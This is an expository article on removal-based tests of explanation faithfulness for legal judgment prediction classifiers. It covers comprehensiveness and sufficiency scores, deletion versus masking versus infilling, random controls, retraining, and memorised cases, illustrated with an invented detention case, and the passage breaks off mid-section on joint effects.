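# Testing explanations of legal text classifiers by removing sentences from the case

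## What a removal test is meant to show

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting how a court decided a case from a text that describes the facts. A classifier does this by assigning the text one label from a fixed set. For the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, the label is violation or no violation. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) provides about 11,500 of these cases. For the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, the country's last court of appeal, the label is approval or dismissal of the appeal. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) provides 85,000 cases in German, French and Italian. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) provides more than 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, from which a model predicts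 the charge, the applicable law articles and the prison term. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer form of this task, in which the model receives the facts and one charge and decides whether the facts establish the charge.

"Prediction" overstates what some of this work does, because the input can carry traces of the outcome. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff in Strasbourg draft the facts section while the case is running and finalise it only after the court has decided. Swiss clerks draft the facts alongside the legal reasoning and often word them to support it.

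A classifier gives each possible label a score, usually a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A model predicts "violation" whether its confidence in that label is 0.90 or 0.55, so a change in confidence can reveal an effect that leaves the label unchanged. Confidence is not the same as the chance of being right, and it doesn't closely match how hard the judges found the case. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) compared Strasbourg classifiers with the way the judges' votes had split and found only limited alignment. These limits don't rule out a removal test, because it compares the same model's confidence on the original and edited texts.

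A lawyer who gets "violation, 0.90" will want to know why, and explanations come in several forms. A rationale is a set of highlighted passages, which the benchmark paper *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes as "snippets that support outputs". An attribution method scores each word or sentence for its influence on the prediction. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applies one such method, SHAP, to Strasbourg cases. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages turns these scores into a rationale. An explanation can also be a reason written in ordinary prose, such as "The detention went on too long without review". This doesn't identify which sentences to delete, so a tester must first decide which passages it refers to. Language models can also explain their own predictions in a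 form that is easier to check. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the model lists the words it treats as important, blanks them out, or rewrites the input so that its own prediction should change.

### A man held for 14 months

In an invented Strasbourg case, a man complains about his detention, and the facts run to some forty paragraphs. In sentence A, the authorities hold him for 14 months without a hearing. In sentence B, a domestic court acknowledges the delay. A few other sentences describe the mine and population of his town, Dorva, and its distance from the capital. A classifier predicts a violation with 0.90 confidence, and the explanation highlights A and B.

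To test this explanation, we delete A and B, leave everything else in place, and run the same model on the shortened text without retraining it. If the model's confidence falls to 0.40, the label flips to "no violation" and the explanation passes. If it falls only to 0.70, the label stays the same, but A and B evidently had some influence. If it stays at 0.88, the model could reach its prediction almost as well without the two sentences that supposedly led to it, and the highlighting looks wrong.

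Researchers also run the test in reverse, giving the model only A and B. If the model relied on them, it should still predict a violation with about the same confidence. Researchers call the score from deleting A and B comprehensiveness and the score from keeping only A and B sufficiency. A careful tester will also delete two sentences about the mine, to measure how much deleting any two sentences lowers the model's confidence.

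### Faithful and plausible

A removal test is meant to show how faithful an explanation is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", from plausibility, which is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". They complain that much of the literature conflates the two, often without naming either.

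The detention case can produce every combination of faithful and plausible explanations. If the model relied on A and B and the explanation highlights A and B, the explanation is faithful. A lawyer will also find it plausible, because a long detention without a hearing is the sort of thing that breaches the Convention. If instead most training cases from Dorva ended in a violation and the model relied on the town's name, an explanation that highlights A and B is equally plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights the word "Dorva" is faithful, but the lawyer will find it absurd because it reveals a fault in the model. Finally, if the model relied on A and B but the explanation highlights the population figure, the explanation is unfaithful and too implausible to mislead anyone.

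The most worrying explanations are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge no reason to look further. El Kacemi and colleagues make the same point about Strasbourg classifiers, where such an explanation can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled.

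Asking lawyers whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell what the model was doing would not need the explanation, so their verdicts measure plausibility. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so anyone who looks for a mismatch will always find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, for which model and on which cases. A model might well draw on A, B and the name of the town at once.

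The Dorva example is plausible. When Chalkidis and colleagues inspected a model's attention weights (internal numbers that set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text) on a case of police violence, they found high weights on "concussion" and "bruises", but also on "Kharkiv", the city where it happened. They then trained and tested their models again on texts in which tags such as LOCATION replaced every name. The retrained version of the model that had highlighted Kharkiv scored 80.2 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100, compared with 80.5 for the original. Because the researchers trained a new model for the comparison, the result shows that such a model can do without names, but not whether the original used them.

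Tests on a fixed model address the question more directly. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) replaced the name of the lower court in Swiss appeals with that of another court. This flipped the predicted label in some cases, although the name takes up only about 7 words in texts that average 350. In Strasbourg data, Santosh, Xu and colleagues reversed a prediction by inserting the single word "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation. The word occurs in a stock opening sentence about the applicant and their lawyer. Nearly all inadmissible cases contain that sentence, and the dataset counts those cases as non-violations although the court never examined their merits. In the training data, 68% of the non-violation cases contain "represented", against 17% of the violation cases. A faithful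 explanation of that model would have to highlight the word, even though it has no legal bearing on the outcome.

### The inference and what it needs

A removal test is based on the idea that if the model relied on a piece of text, removing it should change the prediction. Testers therefore count a large change as evidence for the explanation and no change as evidence against it, though both inferences require assumptions.

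One assumption is that the edited text is a fair input. The classifier learned from complete statements of facts, so a text with missing sentences may be unlike anything in its training data. Its confidence could then fall because the text is unfamiliar, regardless of what A and B contributed. For this reason, in their removal tests on Swiss cases, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues deleted sentences without marking the gaps, to keep the remaining text as natural as possible.

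The test also assumes that no other text gives the same information as the removed sentence. Deleting sentence A from the detention case leaves B, in which a domestic court acknowledges the delay. B still contains much of the information in A, so the classifier's confidence may hardly change. The same may happen if B is deleted and A is kept. Someone who tested one sentence at a time would then conclude that neither mattered. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this problem with an old example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller writes mainly about the internal parts of neural networks but extends the argument to any intervention where many causes act at once.

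It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact duplication of this kind in large language models, and that causes in a network often add up, in which case each removal has at least a small effect. Santosh, Xu and colleagues trained simple decision trees to predict which Convention articles an applicant had invoked, then repeatedly deleted the most predictive words and retrained. Accuracy barely dropped over several rounds because the trees could use other words on the same topic. This is evidence that legal texts repeat predictive signals, but not that one fixed model uses all of them. Deleting A and B together, as well as separately, guards against the possibility that it does.

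The remaining assumption is that the change is not noise. Some systems change their answers even when the text stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions distilled from real cases to leading language models of the time. The models sometimes named different winners when given the identical question again, even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output, at zero. A tester who deletes a sentence from such a question and sees the winner change learns little without also rerunning the original.

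A conventional classifier normally gives the same number for the same text, but a small edit anywhere in the text can change that number. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) removed passages from Strasbourg cases and scored the loss of confidence on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means as much loss as blanking out the entire text. Their best method for choosing passages scored 0.78, while choosing at random scored 0.45. Random choice uses no information about the model, yet it reached more than half of the best score, which is why the test should include the two sentences about the mine.

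The error depends on which of these assumptions fails. If the remaining text supports the same prediction as the removed sentences, a faithful explanation looks unfaithful. If the edited text is unlike the model's training data, or small edits cause large changes in the output, an unfaithful explanation can look faithful.

### Why law makes it harder

Legal cases are longer than film reviews, a common testing ground for this kind of work, which often say the same thing throughout. In the training data of Chalkidis and colleagues, the average case has 2,421 words and 43 separate facts, so one sentence is a small part of it. Many classifiers also cannot process the whole text. BERT, the language model on which most of these classifiers build, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and El Kacemi and colleagues report that about 80% of their Strasbourg training cases exceed this.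 They keep the first 256 tokens and the last 256. If sentence A is in the middle of such a case, the model never receives it, so deleting it can have no effect, however much it mattered to the judges. Other systems avoid this cut by processing the text in chunks and combining the results, but length remains a difficulty. Niklaus and colleagues found that their predictions for Swiss appeals got worse as the facts got longer.

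Legal facts also matter in combination. Fourteen months in detention may be lawful if a judge reviewed it regularly, and a missing hearing matters less if the man was released after a day. The complaint depends on both facts together. Criminal offences are deliberately defined this way. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists conduct, state of mind, harm, causation, and exceptions such as self-defence among the conditions that can decide a case. A charge that requires intent fails without proof of it, even if every other element is present.

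This is a problem for explanations that score each sentence separately. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such explanations assume the parts of the input contribute independently, though they don't endorse that assumption themselves. If a model needs both the 14 months and the missing hearing, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the two losses add up to more than that effect. If A and B are near-duplicates, the two losses add up to almost nothing. The same pair of sentences could produce either result, depending on how the model combines them.

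A removal test measures only causal influence on the model's output, but a lawyer also needs the cause to be legally valid. Chen and colleagues argue that changing intent or the severity of the harm may properly change the outcome, while changing the defendant's ethnicity or wealth should not. If deleting the name "Dorva" lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30, an explanation that highlights the name easily passes the removal test, even though a court could not give the name as a reason for its judgment.

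## Choosing the sentences and taking them out

To delete sentences A and B from the detention case, a tester has to decide how large a passage to remove, who picks it and what to leave in its place. Any of these choices can change the result.

### How much text to remove at once

Most attribution methods score individual words or tokens. Removing single words suits a model that relies on one telling word, such as "Dorva", or "represented" in the Strasbourg data, but most words matter far less. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting a single word only marginally lowers a classifier's accuracy, even in texts much shorter than court cases. In their Strasbourg experiments, Namazov and colleagues made one of their two extraction methods pick runs of at least five tokens, because a single token is very unlikely to be a meaningful rationale. They also had it pick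 several runs per case, since a legal decision seldom rests on one passage.

A sentence is easier for a lawyer to assess, and deleting a whole one usually leaves grammatical text. But the lawyers who marked up Swiss appeals for Santosh and colleagues found whole sentences too large, because parts of the same sentence can support opposite outcomes, so the researchers let them mark parts of sentences. Suppose the detention case includes the sentence "The prosecutor twice asked for more time without giving reasons, but the man's lawyer agreed to both extensions." The first half supports finding a violation and the second half counts against it. Deleting the first half might lower the model's confidence in a violation from 0.90 to 0.82, and deleting the second might raise it to 0.96. Deleting the whole sentence might leave it at 0.89, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the sentence barely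 affected the prediction.

This kind of splitting is hard to automate. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop will cut the citation "Axel Springer AG v. Germany [GC], no. 39954/08" into three pieces, and no punctuation mark reliably shows where a supporting fact ends and an opposing one begins. Santosh and colleagues avoided the problem by having the lawyers label the neutral passages too, so that the labels divided up the facts.

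Legal facts work in combination, so a tester must remove them in groups as well as singly. Dividing a case into smaller units greatly increases the number of possible groups. Forty passages form 780 pairs and 91,390 sets of four. Santosh and colleagues removed one to four passages with the same label at a time, which produced about 28,000 edited texts from only 74 cases.

Removing whole paragraphs instead of sentences leaves fewer units to test. It also suits Strasbourg judgments, because the Court numbers its paragraphs and cites them in its reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used these citations to compare the facts that a language model relied on in its written assessments with the facts that the Court relied on. The model cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the Court about 13. But one paragraph can contain both sentence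 A and the description of the mine, and a tester who deletes the paragraph cannot tell which of them mattered.

The size of the passages removed can even reverse the test's result. In a small trial on 50 maths word problems, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much a model's answers depended on the removed text. One model scored 0.13 out of 1 when they removed single tokens and 0.80 when they removed whole steps of its reasoning. For case facts, it seems best to use the smallest passages that each state one complete fact, and then to test them in groups.

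### Whose sentences to remove

Removing the passages that an explanation highlights tests whether the explanation is faithful. A lawyer can also choose the passages, and removing those tests whether the model responds to the same facts as the lawyer.

Suppose the classifier relies on the name "Dorva", the explanation correctly highlights the name, and a lawyer marks sentences A and B. Deleting A and B barely changes the prediction. This shows that the model relies little on the sentences the lawyer marked, but it isn't evidence against the explanation, which didn't highlight them. A tester who confused the two uses would reject an accurate explanation because of a fault in the model.

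The Swiss study removes passages marked by lawyers, who read the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, and marked the facts that supported or opposed the outcome. Santosh and colleagues call the resulting change in the model's confidence an explainability score, but they measure whether the model responds to each passage in the direction the lawyers marked. The test doesn't show whether a rationale highlighted by another method is faithful. A later section gives the results.

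There is some evidence that the two kinds of score are at most weakly related. Basu and Chakraborty used a dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. They measured how far explanations overlapped with the human marks and how well they did in a removal test. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in all three models. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so the study could have missed a weaker one, but agreement with people would have to correlate much more strongly with faithfulness to stand in for it.

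### What to leave in the gap

Suppose the central passage of the detention case reads: "Police arrested the man on 3 March 2017. The authorities held him for 14 months without a hearing. He then appeared before a judge, who released him. The regional court later acknowledged the delay. It awarded him nothing." The second sentence is A and the fourth is B. A tester who wants to remove A has at least five options.

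| Way of removing | What now stands between the arrest and the judge |
|---|---|
| Seamless deletion | Nothing |
| Masking or padding | A run of special tokens that carry no meaning |
| Visible marker | "[redacted]" |
| Neutral placeholder | "Some time passed." |
| Replacement by another model | A new sentence, such as "He spent the night at the police station." |

Seamless deletion is the simplest method, and it leaves ordinary words in an ordinary order. But without A, the man seems to go straight from his arrest to a judge. The text now describes a prompt hearing instead of a long detention, which favors the state. If the model's confidence in a violation falls to 0.40, the model may be responding to that apparent prompt hearing. B also now refers to a delay that nothing in the passage explains. If B is deleted instead, the "It" in "It awarded him nothing" no longer has a court to refer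 to.

Masking avoids joining sentences that don't belong together. It works reasonably well with BERT, which learned language by guessing words hidden behind a mask token. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing the same random words from short texts. They assumed that the method that lowered accuracy least produced the input least unfamiliar to the model. The two best methods were using the mask token and using a setting that makes the model skip the chosen words. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best option in one comparison, and replacing their internal representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more in another.

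That ranking doesn't carry over to models that generate text one word at a time, because most of them were trained without a mask token. Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2, an early model of this type, on sentences from film reviews. They measured an explanation's win rate, the share of random selections of the same number of words that it beats in a removal test. One explanation method had a win rate of 59.8% when they deleted words and about 13% when they masked them. They attributed the difference to the degenerate outputs that masking causes in such models.

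A visible marker shows that text has been removed, but a language model may react to the marker itself. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, replaced words with hash signs for one model, Llama 3. When they replaced all the words in a food recall notice, the model replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing, instead of naming a hazard. With film reviews, it replied that the text was missing in only 19% of cases. A marker in a court file could also have its own meaning. Swiss courts redact the parties' names before publication, so the training data for a classifier of their judgments already contains redactions, though not of whole sentences.

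A placeholder can repair the grammar and the chronology, but it may not be neutral to the classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. A classifier of detention cases might treat "Some time passed", placed between an arrest and a first hearing, as a sign of delay. Basu and Chakraborty use a cruder filler of words drawn at random from other texts, leaving out words that point to a particular label. This keeps the text at its original length but makes the filled part nonsense.

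Another language model can write a fluent replacement, but it may restore what the tester removed. Pham and colleagues examined a method that uses BERT to suggest substitutes for each word and averages the classifier's predictions over them. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for take-off, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement was nearly always the same word. The method therefore gave "hot" almost no influence, and still did after the researchers randomised weights in the classifier, which shows that the score depended little on the classifier. Legal prose is full of predictable wording, and whole facts can be inferred from context. If the tester removes a sentence about a long detention between an arrest and a court's acknowledgement of "the delay", a model that fills the gap will probably write about a long detention again. If it writes instead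 that the man spent one night at the police station, the tester has changed the facts of the case and has to ask whether the legally correct outcome has changed too.

### When damaged text changes the prediction

With all five options, confidence may fall merely because the text looks unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be, using an image classifier that was right 76.7% of the time on intact pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures with the same damage was right 63.5% of the time, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

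Hase and colleagues agree that there is a problem but describe it differently. They argue that when the model is fixed, the tester's change to the input is always what changed the prediction. The problem is how people interpret the result. They expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers the model started from. Two classifiers trained on the same Strasbourg cases could agree on every intact text and still react differently to a case with A masked out. Their removal scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to detention law.

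These reactions can be arbitrary, as tests with blank text show. Randl and colleagues gave three small language models 200 film reviews, half of them positive, and covered more and more of each text. Even with every word covered, the label flipped in only about half of the cases. The smallest model called every blank review negative, so reviews it had already called negative could not flip, however good the explanation. These were models from 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, but the same problem applies to any classifier with two labels, because it must give a blank text one of them. Running a classifier once on a blank text reveals this default label. If a Strasbourg classifier's default is "violation", deleting A and B may never flip the detention case.

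*ICE* measures how much the assessment of an explanation depends on how text is removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, sentence pairs and news items. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest. They either deleted the rest or replaced it with words from other texts, and counted how many of 50 random token selections the explanation beat.

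The largest gap between deletion and infilling came from one of the Llama models on the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first. With deletion, its explanations had a win rate of 86.4% and looked very faithful. With infilling, their win rate was 42.6%, which is worse than picking words at random. This 44-point gap is extreme, since the median gap across the short texts was only 1.7 points, and another model scored 77% on the same task with both methods. Still, in 5 of the 28 comparisons that used attention weights as the explanation, switching between deletion and infilling changed whether the explanation counted as better than chance.

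Which method gives the higher win rate also depends on the length of the text. On short texts, deletion did better in about two thirds of the comparisons. On long film reviews, infilling did better for four of the seven models, and the win rate for the Llama model from the previous example rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infilling. According to Basu and Chakraborty, this is probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded fragment, while infilling preserves its length. They cut off every text at 512 tokens and used no legal texts. Strasbourg cases are several times longer, so we can't safely predict from these results which method would give the higher win rate for an explanation of a court case.

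Damaged text can also give the wrong explanations good scores. Some methods find a rationale by trying many sets of words and keeping the one with the best removal score. Hase and colleagues compared several methods, allowing each the same number of model runs, typically 1,000 per explanation. Random search, which tries sets at random and keeps the best one, beat LIME, a widely used attribution method, in nine of ten comparisons of sufficiency. They note that good scores are easier to find when the inputs are unnatural, because some combinations of missing words push the model's confidence to one extreme or the other. A rationale found by search can therefore score well just because the gaps in the text disrupt the classifier.

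### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to also remove random passages as controls, which have to resemble the rationale. If the explanation highlights two whole sentences, each control should be two whole sentences of about the same length, because removing scattered words damages a text in a different way. The controls should also come from the parts of the case that the model receives as input. Removing any other text can't change the model's prediction, so any explanation would look good by comparison.

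One control is not enough. Basu and Chakraborty calculate the probability that a random selection would do as well as the explanation by chance as

p = (1 + k) / (M + 1),

where M is the number of random selections and k is the number that score at least as well as the explanation. If the only control is the pair of sentences about the mine, p cannot fall below 1/2, however clearly A and B win. With 50 controls it can fall to 1/51, or about 0.02. The price is some fifty times as much computing. For 500 short texts this took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, but court cases take longer.

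Comparing an explanation with random selection is worth the extra computation. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method in *ICE* did worse than random selection. A raw score would not have shown this, because removing almost anything lowers a model's confidence. In a separate set of 120 tests on models' written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness scores with win rates. The two disagreed in 53 tests, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those.

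The neutral passages in the Swiss data are suitable controls for testing whether the model agrees with lawyers, but not for testing an explanation. A lawyer would label the sentence that names Dorva as neutral, but the classifier may depend on it. Random controls correct only for the average damage from deleting a sentence, and some deletions do more damage than others. Deleting A changes the order of events in the case, for example, whereas the account still makes sense without the sentence about the mine.

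It therefore helps to remove the same passages in several ways. If deletion, masking and infilling all lower the classifier's confidence much more than their controls do, the drop is unlikely to come from damage that only one method causes. When the methods disagree, Basu and Chakraborty suggest treating the results as a range. This is sensible, although it leaves the tester without a definite answer.

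Using several methods also guards against a bias that Pham and colleagues found, where a removal test can favour an explanation simply because both remove text in the same way. They compared explanations produced by deleting each word with explanations produced by having BERT replace it. The deletion-based explanations scored better when the test deleted words, and the BERT-based ones scored better when the test had BERT replace them. An earlier study had used only the BERT-based test and concluded that the BERT-based explanations were better.

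Another remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. The resulting models were much less affected by missing words and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. Their comprehensiveness scores were often much lower than those of ordinary models, by up to 24 points for explanations found by random search, which suggests that unnatural inputs had inflated the ordinary scores. But the method only helps someone who is still building a classifier, because a tester examining one already in use would have to change it first.

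Hooker and colleagues use a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use an attribution method to rank the parts of every input in both the training data and the test data, then replace the highest-ranked share with a fixed value. Next they train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, so that the altered test inputs resemble the ones it learned from, and measure its accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method was at finding useful information. They repeat this for different shares, with five training runs each, and compare the results with those from random rankings.

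Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They removed the useless features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though those features had mattered, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

ROAR has the same drawback as retraining the Strasbourg models without names: it tests a different model from the one explained. A classifier retrained without the sentences about long detention might learn to use town names, even if the original did not rely on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy stays the same, they argue, either the inputs were useless or other inputs duplicated them.

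ROAR also can't assess a single prediction. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that it concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. ROAR can help a developer choose between attribution methods for a whole collection of cases, but the lawyer who wants to know why the classifier predicted a violation for the man from Dorva needs a test on the original model.

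### Cases the model has already read

None of these remedies helps if a language model learned the outcome of a case in training. Court judgments are public, so a model could link the man's name in the detention case to the outcome and predict a violation whatever the tester deletes. *Judge AI* (2026), a study in which a language model decides cases from an earlier experiment with human judges, lists this risk among the drawbacks of published decisions.

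Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models memorise Strasbourg cases, especially widely discussed ones. For their main study of GPT-5.4, they therefore chose 30 judgments published from April 2025 onwards. The model's training data ran until the end of August 2025, so it could still have included about half of them. Older models would be less likely to have been trained on these judgments, but they would no longer represent the state of the art.

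In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested language models on a related task. The models read passages from American judgments that cite an earlier case and chose from five options what the earlier case had decided. When they saw only the citation, the strongest still chose correctly about three times in four, against one in five by chance, so they had evidently learned a good deal of case law. Demir also replaced the names and citations with invented ones, a check that Arvin (2025) had introduced in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*. This lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so the models could mostly answer without recognising the case.

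Nobody appears to have measured how often a model keeps its prediction because it recognizes the case, after a tester has removed the decisive facts. Demir's results can't answer this question, because choosing a holding from a list is a different task from predicting an outcome from facts. But the citation-only condition would be easy to adapt. A tester could delete all the facts, leave the name of the case and the Convention article, and see how often the model still gets the outcome right. The comparison has to account for uneven outcomes in the data, since in the study by Raina and colleagues a model that always answered "violation" would have been right 77% of the time.

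If the model does recognise the detention case, its confidence may stay at 0.88 after A and B are deleted. The conclusion that it did not need A or B could be correct for this prediction, since it may have simply recalled the outcome. It would be a mistake to apply that conclusion to new cases, where the model has no outcome to recall and may rely on such facts. If the model both recalls the outcome and uses the facts, its memory can hide the effect of deleting A and B, as a duplicate sentence would.

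Replacing names, places and dates before the test makes recognition less likely, but a distinctive set of facts can still identify a case. Anonymising can also remove an influence that the test should detect, for example if the classifier relied on the town's name, "Dorva", because of a pattern in its training data.

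## Scoring the change in prediction

To score the explanation of the detention case, a tester runs the classifier on four versions of the facts. Its confidence in a violation is 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on sentences A and B alone, 0.55 on the text without A and B, and 0.50 with everything masked. All four figures are for "violation" because the model predicted that label from the full text. The tester keeps using that label even if the other one scores higher on a reduced version.

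### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from the ERASER benchmark, where DeYoung and colleagues based them on earlier work:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is the model's confidence in its original label. For A and B, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the rationale is kept, so a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

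Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident once the rationale was removed, which is odd if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident on the rationale alone than on the full text. This is less odd, and one might expect it in a contested case, where the rationale leaves out the facts that favour the other side. On reports of clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.138 for one method.

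Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed the sufficiency score so that high values are good, and they counted any gain in confidence as zero:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

Comprehensiveness is still 0.35, but sufficiency is now 0.90. One paper can therefore report a sufficiency of 0.10 and another 0.90 for the same result. Namazov and colleagues use the reversed form for Strasbourg cases.

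These formulas need a rationale with a definite boundary, but many attribution methods only rank the words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also delete the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the losses. If the losses in the detention case were 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40, the average would be 1.38 / 6 = 0.23. The sum is divided by six because the formula also counts the unaltered text, where the loss is zero.

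### Comparison with a blank text

A sufficiency of 0.90 sounds excellent, but a rationale with nothing in it would score 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60. A comprehensiveness of 0.35 sounds modest, but masking the entire text lowers confidence by only 0.40. Carton and colleagues call this 0.40 the null difference and use it to rescale both scores:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of a blank text) / (1 − sufficiency of a blank text)

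normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

For A and B, normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. A and B therefore account for seven eighths of the confidence that the whole text adds. Carton and colleagues limit both scores to between 0 and 1. Without that limit, normalised comprehensiveness could exceed 1, because the text left after removing the evidence of a violation may contain facts that favour the state. If confidence fell to 0.45 without A and B, normalised comprehensiveness would be 1.125.

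Rescaling matters most when a model tends to predict one label. Carton and colleagues used a classifier that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicted "no attack" for an empty text. People had highlighted nothing in one harmless comment, and this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency. After rescaling, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text. The same could easily happen with Swiss appeals, more than three quarters of which end in dismissal. If a model predicts dismissal for an empty text, almost any explanation of a dismissal will look sufficient.

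Rescaling can exaggerate small drops in confidence when the classifier is almost as confident on a blank text as on the full case. If its confidence on a blank text were 0.88, the null difference would be 0.02, and a meaningless drop of 0.01 would count as a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.5. If its confidence on a blank text were 0.90 or more, the null difference would be zero and the score would be undefined. The blank text should match the method of removal. Carton and colleagues delete words, so their blank text is an empty input, while Namazov and colleagues mask words and use a fully masked text.

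### Flips and signed changes

The flip rate is the share of tested cases in which the predicted label changes. With two labels, this happens when the classifier's confidence in the original label falls below 0.50. With sentences A and B removed, its confidence in a violation is 0.55, so it still predicts a violation. The explanation therefore fails a flip test, even though it scores very well on normalised comprehensiveness.

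In this case the flip test is too strict. Even masking every word only lowers confidence to 0.50, so masking a rationale could flip the label only if the remaining facts counted against a violation. In a borderline case the test is too lenient, because a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label but means very little. When Santosh and colleagues replaced the names of lower courts in Swiss appeals, confidence changed by only a few percentage points on average, but up to about 5% of the labels flipped.

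Flips are still worth counting because users see the classifier's label. Counting them by direction, as Santosh and colleagues do, can show a tendency that a single rate would hide. One of their German models tended towards dismissal, switching from approval to dismissal in 2.28% of the tests and from dismissal to approval in 0.43%.

Namazov and colleagues also score accuracy by computing F1 against the court's actual outcomes, once on the rationales alone and once on the texts without them. This score can disagree with the confidence scores, because a model may become less confident but more often right. Carton and colleagues found this on a set of reading comprehension questions. When the model was given only the passages people had marked, it lost some confidence (a sufficiency of 0.85), but its accuracy rose.

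The scores so far treat a rationale as support for the prediction. Santosh and colleagues also wanted to detect passages that count against it, so they keep the sign of the change:

signed change = p(full text) − p(text without the passage)

A passage scores positive if it supported the prediction and negative if it opposed it. The two halves of the sentence about the prosecutor's requests for more time score 0.08 and −0.06.

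Santosh and colleagues then use the sign of the change in confidence to label each passage as supporting, opposing or neutral. Taken literally, this makes a passage neutral only if deleting it leaves the confidence exactly the same, but nearly every deletion changes it slightly. They acknowledge that their evaluation ignores the size of the change. A tester could instead call a passage neutral when deleting it changes the confidence no more than most random deletions do.

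### Sentences that repeat or depend on each other

Suppose the tester now deletes A and B one at a time. Without A the classifier's confidence is 0.88, and without B it is 0.87. The losses are 0.02 and 0.03, so each sentence looks almost irrelevant, although deleting both costs 0.35. The part of the loss that single deletions miss is

joint effect = loss for the pair − loss for A − loss for B = 0.35 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.30.

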